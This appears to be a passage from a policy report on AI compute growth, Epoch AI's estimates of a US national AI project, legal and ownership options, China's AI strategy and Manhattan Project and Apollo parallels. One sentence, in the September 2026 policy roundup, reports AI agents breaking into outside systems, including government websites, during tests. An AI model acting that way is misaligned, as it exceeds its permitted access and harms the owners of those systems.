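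Public opposition could slow AI progress further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. A software-driven explosion could happen on existing chips, but the slower feedback loop, in which AI revenue pays for more chips, depends on developers being allowed to build data centres.

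## How fast is computing power growing, and what could a state project add?

AI companies have increased the computing power they use to train their largest language models about fivefold every year since 2020. Progress today still depends heavily on new chips, although a software-driven intelligence explosion would by definition not need them. A government could add computing power to AI research more directly than it could add anything else, because it can buy chips, pool the ones companies already have and find electricity to run them.

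### The growth rates

The table's rates for training compute, new chip sales and chip performance per dollar come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The other rates come from separate Epoch AI estimates.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Total stock of AI chips, by computing power, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
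| Computing power of the largest data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the new AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since 2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold | 20 months |

Training compute is growing by an estimated four to six times a year. It has grown faster than the supply of chips because companies have given their largest training runs a growing share of the chips and run them for longer.

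The stock of chips is now growing more slowly than its long-run rate. Sales of new computing power rose about sixfold in 2023 but have risen only 2.5-fold a year since, and growth in the stock must approach that lower rate as older chips become a smaller share of it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. For running millions of automated researchers, the more relevant figure is the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold over the same year on a measure that also counts memory and the connections between chips.

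Researchers count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

AI now draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost at $38 billion.

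Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that their capital investments exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

### What could slow the growth

Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and without that increase, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects companies to reach that limit around 2027.

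The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that they could grow only as fast as the stock does. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster.

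Money could run short sooner. The Next Web (2026) reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown about 23%. The combined free cash flow of Fitzgerald's four companies (the cash left after investing) fell 70% in a year. Forecasts shown by the investment firm Vanguard have analysts expecting spending to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at their recent pace, the combined computing power of each year's new chips would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

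Those forecasts may be too low. In January 2026 analysts expected the largest companies to spend about $485 billion on AI that year, and by July they expected $730 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Physical shortages are already holding companies back. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, as an emerging binding constraint. This memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

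### What a slowdown would do to AI's abilities

Slower growth in computing power would delay more capable AI but not stop progress. Epoch AI doesn't expect a "wall" in 2029, even if the leading companies can no longer expand, because they could still buy more chips on a constant budget, chips would keep improving, and researchers could train better models on the same hardware.

According to Tadepalli, time horizons have been doubling every 131 days, with 46% of the growth due to better software and the rest to more compute. These figures give a rough idea of the delay. The last column of the table shows how long AI would need to get from tasks that take a person a working day to tasks that take a working month, assuming that the software part of the growth continues unchanged and the compute part shrinks in proportion to the growth rate of training compute.

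| Growth in training compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | From one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (the trend) | 131 days | 19 months |
| 2.5-fold (recent growth in chip sales) | 171 days | 25 months |
| 1.5-fold (flat spending) | 220 days | 32 months |
| none | 285 days | 41 months |

Halving the growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold would therefore cause a delay of about six months. When the AI Futures Project allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, its adjusted takeoff dates moved back by a similar amount, between half a year and a year.

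The actual delay could be longer, because software progress probably wouldn't continue at the same pace. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better algorithms have historically depended on growing compute, and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The delay could also be shorter if automated researchers made software improve faster.

### Epoch's estimate of a national project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates how large a training run the United States could manage by the end of 2027 if the government consolidated private companies' AI resources and investment reached the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. It assumes ample money and political support and considers only physical limits.

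At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in a year, which would be about $122 billion in 2025. NASA's spending at the peak of the Apollo programme was 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho supposed that the project spent the larger sum each year for three years, with 80% of it going on hardware. A dollar's worth of H100 chips can do 2.2×10^10 operations a second, and they assumed this would rise by 30% a year. The run would last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and use 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. A final factor of 2 reflects the use of less precise numbers, which chips can process twice as fast:

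0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10^29 FLOP

Spending at the Manhattan Project's level would give half as much.

Berg and Ho also estimated how many chips the United States would have anyway, by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales and assuming that the country would keep its share of the world's AI compute. This gave the equivalent of about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, which they calculated could do 3×10^29 FLOP in 100 days. With the 40% utilisation from their other calculation, the result is closer to 1.8×10^29. Their headline figure, 2×10^29, is about 10,000 times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

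They calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027. A government could direct that power to the project, or it could enlarge a site already under construction, such as the one in Abilene, Texas, by taking about 2% of the state's generating capacity.

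In an earlier report, Epoch examined whether companies could reach this scale by 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could reach it about two years sooner.

They attribute about one of those years to pooling the country's chips. This would give a single project four to five times as much compute as the largest company has, roughly the increase a company gets from a year of normal growth.

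Extra money explains little of the other year. The Apollo-sized budget matched what American companies were on course to spend, so Berg and Ho's two calculations gave similar totals. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from devoting nearly all the chips to one training run, whereas companies use most of theirs for experiments and customers.

### What private companies have already supplied

By 2026 private investment had overtaken the Apollo budget. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion, about three times Apollo's $244 billion, though their total includes warehouses and projects outside the United States. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, makes a fairer comparison by estimating investment in AI data centres within the country. This was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as Apollo at its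 peak. The estimate attributes to AI all spending on computers above the earlier trend.

The four companies' quarterly spending has since grown by more than half. If the national total grew equally fast, it reached about 1.2% of GDP by the third quarter, as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined at their peaks. Chan and colleagues also find that AI companies are spending a larger share of GDP than the two programmes together.

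Another $244 billion a year from the government would now raise spending by about a third. At best, that would buy a third more chips, equal to about two months of growth in training compute at its recent rate. Extra public money in 2026 would therefore do little to speed up AI unless private investment fell. If investors cut back in 2027 or 2028, continued government spending could make a much larger difference.

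The chips have also arrived earlier than Berg and Ho expected. If the world's stock of working AI chips grows 2.6-fold in 2026, from about 16 million H100-equivalents, and the United States has 72% of them, the share Epoch AI estimates for chips delivered since 2022, the country will have about 30 million by the end of the year. Berg and Ho expected it to have fewer than that at the end of 2027.

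However, their power estimate now looks too low. It allows about 270 watts for each H100-equivalent, but OpenAI's data centres needed about 1,100 watts for each at the end of 2025. Even if the whole stock of chips became 40% more efficient in each of the next two years, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts, twice the original estimate.

A single site of that size is no longer realistic by the end of 2027. Meta's Hyperion, which should overtake Colossus 2, will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP in 100 days would need about eight such sites working together. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. Over 100 days, that would supply less than a tenth of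 the computing needed for the national project's run.

Companies use far less than all of their computing power on any single training run. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, although outside guesses for Anthropic's Mythos are around 10^27. The Colossus 2 data center could do ten times as much as that in 100 days. Anthropic said in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

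Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies use much of their compute for experiments to find the best training methods before starting a long, expensive run. It adds that Grok 4 learned from more data than any other model at the time but didn't seem markedly better than smaller competitors. This weakens the case for a single training run of 2×10^29 FLOP. A national project might learn more by using the same compute for thousands of experiments.

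### What a government could still add

Pooling compute would still give a state project the equivalent of about a year's growth in training compute. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute together had the equivalent of at most about 6.4 million H100s, just under four times what OpenAI had alone. Training compute grows that much in ten months. Taking every working AI chip in the country would have given a project nearly seven times OpenAI's supply, equal to 14 months of growth. The advantage will shrink if the leading companies keep increasing their share of the world's chips. But if the overall growth of compute slows, a fourfold gain will put the project more than ten months ahead.

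Most chips outside the leading laboratories already run the models that more than a billion people use, power social media feeds, or serve the cloud companies' other customers. If a project took them all, those services would stop, and so would the revenue that helps pay for new chips. A project could avoid much of this by pooling only the companies' research compute, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the others would then have to stop separate experiments that they consider worth paying for.

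A government could also get supplies ahead of other buyers. Berg and Ho suggest invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give selected orders priority. Officials used the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating for scarce materials. But priority redistributes goods without producing more of them. If American AI companies would have bought the same chips anyway, priority gives a national project nothing beyond what it would gain by pooling those companies' chips. Washington also has only partial control over the most serious shortage, high-bandwidth memory, because two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production.

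Electricity and permits are more promising, because a government can add to their total supply. It could approve sites and power lines faster, override local opposition, or direct existing power stations to serve a data centre. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months this would save. Since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, even a large improvement would mostly affect what companies could run in 2028 and later.

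Buying more chips in a tight market would push up their price, an effect Berg and Ho left out. The cost of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. Suppose the government added its $244 billion to the companies' $730 billion, and this raised prices by 30%. The total would buy only about 3% more chips than the companies could have bought alone at the old prices. Chipmakers would respond to higher prices by expanding, but new factories take years to build.

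Scaling up in stages would also cause delays. Berg and Ho note that companies normally do a series of smaller training runs before a much larger one, to find faults before they become expensive. They suggest this may be part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A project trying to jump several hundredfold in size would have more of these steps, and couldn't do them all at once however much it spent. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, might both persuade a government to start a national project and cut off its supply of hardware.

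Merging the companies would take time too. Their researchers use different software, and their models are designed for different chips. Berg and Ho's estimate doesn't include time for contracts, lawsuits, security clearances or replacing staff who would rather leave than work for the government. Those delays could easily cancel out the benefit. A year's growth in compute accounts for only part of a year's progress in AI, and better software supplies much of the rest. By Tadepalli's figures, the compute accounts for about six and a half months of the growth in time horizons. If the reorganisation stopped progress for longer than that, the project would be behind where the companies would have been without it.

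## Who has proposed a national AI project, and what would it consist of?

Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power a national AI project could assemble, but they didn't say who would run it or own the AI it produced. Most people who call for such a project leave those questions open too. They have used "Manhattan Project" to mean anything from a computing platform for scientists to a merger of the leading AI companies. The proposals below run from least to most government control, and the United States has started only the first.

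### Coordination and funding

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order (Federal Register, 2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime bomb programme, is to lead the effort and build a platform that gives scientists access to federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

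The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. It doesn't aim to build AGI, and it leaves AI companies privately owned and free to choose their own research. So despite the comparison in the order, it isn't a national AI project.

The Genesis Mission is also far smaller than a national AI project would be. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that members of the administration were comparing its scale to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. But the Energy Department's first round of funding, in December 2025, was about $320 million, an amount that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now invest in under four hours. The executive order also set a modest first test, giving the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. Even complete success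 would reveal little about whether a government could build AGI, because the mission relies on companies to develop the most capable models.

Other proposals in this group do mention AGI, but give little detail about what the government would do. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* after the 2024 election. The memo recommended "moonshot" programmes to drive progress on AGI, modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. It also promised "cost-effective moves", although the Manhattan Project was very expensive.

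Some writers want a national effort but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. An essay in Lawfare argues that the project was too narrow and that Apollo is a better template for an effort involving all of society. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* uses arms production in the Second World War as its model, when Franklin Roosevelt worked with private manufacturers and didn't nationalise Detroit's factories.

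The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* calls for a project modeled on the partnership that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Its author had taken part in a forecasting exercise that concluded that a second Manhattan Project wasn't feasible, given the Trump administration's view of the government's role in the economy. Under the proposal, the government would act mainly as a security partner, protecting private laboratories and giving them guidelines. Warp Speed could promise to buy any vaccine that passed its trials, but supporters of an AI version would have to specify what the government was buying and how it would determine whether it had received it.

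### A place at the front of the queue

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The commission advises Congress but cannot start programmes itself. In November 2024 it put AGI first among the proposals in its annual report. In its *Recommendations*, it asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI.

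The commission suggested two measures. Congress would authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give items needed for AI a "DX rating", the highest priority in the government's purchasing system. The commission named no budget, director or deadline, and didn't say whether the companies would merge or who would own the resulting AI.

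Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, complained that the commission barely argued for its proposal. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, he noted that the report runs to almost 800 pages and has a detailed section on AI competition with China, but as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear only in the recommendation itself. The section on competition lists military uses such as autonomous drones and better targeting, which Ball thought were unlikely to depend on large general-purpose models.

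Ball suspected that someone had inserted the recommendation to see how the public would react. One clue was its definition of AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which didn't sound like the rest of the report. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), by the commission's researchers, repeats the definition but changes "usurp" to "surpass".

Ball also doubted that the atomic bomb was the right comparison. He suggested that AGI might be more like electricity, which armies need but nobody would consider a weapon. A Manhattan Project for electricity would make little sense. He questioned whether America would win a race run by governments, quoting the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build gigawatt data centres in about six months and put the chips it was buying into a single site.

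Some of Ball's doubts now look mistaken. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, and asked whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion. Companies now spend several times that amount every year, but they do so without a government programme, which weakens the case for the commission's proposal for a different reason. Nobody has answered his practical questions, such as who would choose between the companies' technical approaches, whether their foreign staff could take part, and whether the military would let the public use the result.

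The commission seems to have lost interest in an AGI programme. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a new body to enforce export controls and sanctions. The commission also proposed that Chinese customers rent access to advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them, so that American officials could monitor how the chips are used. It proposed a national goal for quantum computing, called "Quantum First", which is much more specific than its AGI proposal was, with a 2030 deadline, three priority fields and a new software institute. One recommendation on advanced technology is classified, so outsiders can't be sure that the commission dropped the AGI programme entirely.

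The commission published its next report on 18 November 2026, with 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mentions no AGI programme. On AI, the commission now wants rules for private companies. Chinese open models would need independent security checks before handling sensitive work in the United States, and exporters of advanced chips would have to certify that sales to China won't use up manufacturing capacity that America needs.

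### What the law already allows

The DX rating comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, the main law an American president could use to direct industry towards AI without taking it over. Ball thought that applying the rating to everything needed for AGI, from chips and transformers to AI models, would come close to putting those resources under government command. But the rating wouldn't let the government seize a company's property, and it would still have to pay for what it ordered.

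The table shows the main powers and their limits.

| Legal power | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put its own orders first and allocate scarce goods | It has to pay, and it doesn't gain control of the supplier |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Use loans, grants and purchases to expand production | Congress has to provide the money |
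| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Collect information from industry and protect approved agreements between competitors from antitrust law | Companies join the agreements voluntarily |
| Ordinary defence contracts | Pay companies to develop or supply AI | Companies can refuse the terms |
| A new act of Congress | Merge, buy or take over companies | Owners can claim fair compensation under the Constitution |

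These powers suit data centres better than research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed using Title I to get gas turbines and transformers for AI sites, and offering Title III loans to speed up construction in return for stricter security (IFP, 2025). It also suggested using the emergency and national-security exemptions in environmental law to shorten permitting. A government could do all this while leaving every decision about AI research to the companies.

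It is less clear whether the act could force a company to supply AI on terms it had rejected. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was meant to cut it off from military work. The threat showed that officials were willing to consider using the act against a leading AI company, although Hegseth was trying to get an existing product on the government's terms, not to start a project that would build a better one.

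A president would almost certainly need new legislation to nationalise the AI companies or force them to merge. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. A president could, however, begin the coordinated or priority-order versions of a project fairly quickly.

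### A public share of the companies

In 2026 the idea of public ownership attracted politicians with little in common. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a 50% public stake in the leading AI companies. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him calling this a "partnership in this revolution" and "a beautiful thing".

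Supporters of public stakes have different motives from the commission. Lichtenberg describes growing hostility to AI among Trump's own voters, and says the broadcaster Steve Bannon has attacked AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and the power of a few unelected technologists. A public stake would address some of these complaints by giving citizens a share of the profits. It wouldn't necessarily make AI arrive sooner, protect it better from spies, or put the government in charge of it.

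The government's control would depend on the kind of shares it got. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised, and agreed not to take a seat on the board. A similar stake in OpenAI would bring in money if the company did well, but OpenAI would still choose its own research. A 50% stake with full voting rights could let the government block or replace the management, and of the two, only this stake would amount to a national project.

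Trump's remarks didn't settle how large the stakes would be, what voting rights they would carry or how the government would get them. At the $500 billion valuation OpenAI reached in 2025, half of the company would cost $250 billion, about the same as a year of spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP. OpenAI could spend the money on chips, power stations and researchers only if the government bought newly issued shares, because payment for existing shares would go to the investors who sold them. A law requiring companies to hand over shares would avoid the cost, but it would lead to a long constitutional fight and might discourage the private investment that pays for AI's growth.

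### Merging the companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner's version would give the state far more control, though he presented it mainly as a prediction. He argued in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that officials would come to see superintelligence as a weapon and refuse to leave it to start-ups. He compared the likely change of mood to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring COVID-19 to shutting down within weeks, and Congress spent more than 10% of GDP.

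Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). They might form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and the government would work with it much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected all this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. Once the immediate danger had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, just as Boeing built airliners after building bombers.

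He gave several reasons why a government would have to be involved, including espionage, the danger of letting a chief executive command such a powerful weapon, and the need to slow down for safety without being overtaken. He said much less about how the project would work. He said Congress would probably provide checks and balances, but left the details as "a story for another day". He also conceded that a government might not do the work competently.

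His forecast has not yet been settled, but the mood in Washington has moved some way towards what he predicted. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases in September of AI agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month. But the accord was voluntary, and there is no sign so far that the companies will merge. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

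The most detailed American plan is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. They spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris are more concerned with keeping AI secret than with building it quickly. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that America therefore has no real lead to protect until the laboratories are secure. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews and parts of the text are redacted.

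Their project would have three main tasks:

- **Delay China:** use intelligence and other government capabilities to slow Chinese progress towards superintelligence.
- **Secure American research:** build new data centres in remote areas, vet the staff and replace risky Chinese components.
- **Advance the research:** make progress towards a superintelligence that people can control, but only once the work is secure.

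The first group proposes much more than a research programme. They say any version of the project would include offensive operations from the start, and accept that these could provoke retaliation. They think China would eventually retaliate against a private effort too, if it came close to superintelligence.

Harris and Harris thought the Department of Energy was best suited to oversee the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large infrastructure. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run the work day to day. Harris and Harris therefore recommended a partnership in which companies would build the AI, while officials would supervise and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

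They would divide the cost in a similar way. Private investors would keep paying for more capable AI in return for profits from any models that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which they think investors neglect. Harris and Harris doubted that the government could cover everything, because the largest cloud companies were expecting to spend $300 billion in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. The figure for 2026 is more than twice as high.

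This plan has an unresolved weakness. Officials would be least willing to sell the most capable models, so investors might earn less the better the project did. The tax breaks suggested as an extra incentive would have to be very large to replace the revenue from a leading AI model.

Harris and Harris's security advice also conflicts with the largest training run that Berg and Ho considered possible. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between data centres in different states would be too vulnerable, so the project would need to put its computing power in one region. But Berg and Ho's run would need about eight of the largest planned sites working together. A project that followed the advice would probably have to do a much smaller run or wait years for a single site that was large enough.

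Harris and Harris are more open than Aschenbrenner about what remains undecided. They ask how many people should have to approve a major decision, who would check the instructions given to a dangerous model, and how to remove leaders who had been bribed or threatened. They want answers before the project starts, and suggest learning from the command system for nuclear weapons. They also say that many of their security measures would be worth taking even without a national project.

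Few people have called for full public ownership, in which the state would own the laboratories and employ their staff. The journalist Spencer Ackerman did so in 2026. Aschenbrenner thought public ownership possible but expected something closer to defence contracting. The state could buy a company's computers, models and patents, but it couldn't stop the researchers from leaving for a foreign company or giving up AI work. To keep them, a nationalised laboratory would have to offer better pay and conditions than most government jobs do.

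### Does China have a comparable project?

Much of the American case for a national project rests on the belief that China has one or soon will. The public evidence shows that the Chinese state is heavily involved in AI, but not that it is running a centralised programme to build AGI.

Harris and Harris make the strongest case that China has begun a national AI project. They say China's investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure in January 2025 could be seen as a first decisive step towards a national superintelligence strategy. They also cite reports that the AI company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, that local officials warned recruiters away, and that potential investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first.

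Harris and Harris value the investment at $275 billion by adjusting for lower Chinese prices, but at the ordinary exchange rate it was worth about $137 billion. The state-owned Bank of China promised this financing to the whole AI industry over five years. Even at the higher value, that is only $55 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026. The restrictions on DeepSeek's staff are better evidence of official interest. But a government might impose such restrictions to protect any valuable company, and they don't show that the Chinese government directs DeepSeek's research.

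China's published plans have different goals. The commission's researchers found that the Chinese term usually translated as "general AI" refers to systems with broad abilities that serve development goals, such as higher manufacturing productivity. It doesn't emphasize matching human thought, as the American term does. So an American official who reads "general AI" in a Chinese plan as "AGI" could mistake an industrial policy for a race to superintelligence.

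The China specialist Kyle Chan gave a similar account in written testimony to a House committee. He said that China's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. China's army and security agencies also want AI. The country's best models trail American ones by several months or more, and export controls and limited capital leave its laboratories short of computing power. If the government had made AGI its overriding priority, it would probably fix at least the shortage of capital by giving one laboratory most of the money and chips.

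American legislators who are very worried about China describe a different strategy. In a November joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China releases open models, with the backing of state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on them. It also found that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying the abilities of American models. Its first group of recommendations concerns building an American alternative to the Chinese open models. Releasing models openly fits poorly with pursuing a decisive military lead, although a state could publish some models and keep better ones secret.

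China might be hiding a national AI project, as the commission assumes it hides its most advanced work on quantum computing. But everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that America couldn't hide a superintelligence data centre from China, because it would use so much electricity. China would have the same trouble hiding one from American satellites. It could more easily hide an order that put existing laboratories and data centres under one command.

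The AI Futures Project believes it would have heard of such a consolidation. This is weak evidence, since the group has no special access to Chinese decisions, but it is consistent with the published plans and with the shortage of computing power that Chan describes. China could still centralise its efforts later, perhaps faster than the United States could, and an American announcement of a race to AGI would give it a reason to do so.

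## What made the Manhattan Project and Apollo work, and does AI share those conditions?

Supporters of a national AI project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or Apollo, because both met a very hard technical goal on a deadline. Judging whether a state could do the same with AI requires knowing why those two programmes succeeded and how similar ones have fared.

### How the two programmes worked

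The American bomb programme started badly. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939, but *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes it as badly run and short of resources. When British scientists sent a report on their more advanced work, the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his scientists. A physicist from the British programme eventually flew to America to find out why nobody had replied.

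In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, and it got a high priority rating for scarce supplies. Over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three. It grew from plans on paper to 125,310 employees in 22 months, according to historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data (2013).

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
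| From full commitment to success | 3 years (1942–1945) | 8 years (1961–1969) |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1% | 2.2% |
| People working on it at the peak | over 125,000 | about 400,000 |

The costs and shares come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Its 0.4% figure for Apollo excludes the rest of NASA, which partly explains why Berg and Ho's figure was twice as high. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a higher total of $309 billion in 2025 dollars, including facilities, salaries and overheads.

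Private contractors did most of the work in both programmes. The count of 125,000 people covers only contractors' employees. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Officials kept control of the goals, the schedule and the main technical choices. A national AI project that hired companies to build the AI would therefore follow the wartime model, as long as the government made those decisions.

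Groves saved time by paying for several methods at once. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes a meeting in October 1942 at which Groves asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb. They said they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer preparing for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. The Manhattan Project pursued both uranium and plutonium, several ways of enriching uranium and more than one bomb design, and it started building factories before the research was complete.

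Paying for alternatives rescued the project in 1944. The leading bomb design fired one piece of material into another. The first plutonium from a reactor turned out to be unsuitable for this design because the chain reaction would start too early. The design still suited uranium, but the uranium plants weren't enriching it enough. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, took two weeks to reorganise it around a back-up design in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. Groves gave contractors 90 days to build a plant using an enrichment method the project had earlier passed over. Engineers then connected the plants using rival enrichment methods so that each fed the next.

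NASA made Apollo's main choice on paper, comparing three ways of reaching the Moon and committing in 1962 to one in which a small lander leaves a larger craft in lunar orbit. It also flew the Saturn V rocket with every stage working from the first test, instead of adding one stage at a time. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, and The Planetary Society thinks having enough money early helped NASA solve hard problems in time.

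### Testing AI against the conditions

Between the 1973 oil crisis and 2008, the American government spent $118 billion on energy research, more than Apollo cost. The peak annual budget matched Apollo's average, but people generally consider the results less impressive. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference mainly to how clear the goal was and who would use the technology.

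The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one goal, and it was easy to tell whether they had achieved it. Energy research had to diversify supplies, produce commercially competitive technologies and protect the environment, aims that sometimes conflicted. AGI is closer to energy research in this respect, since changing its definition can move forecasts by decades.

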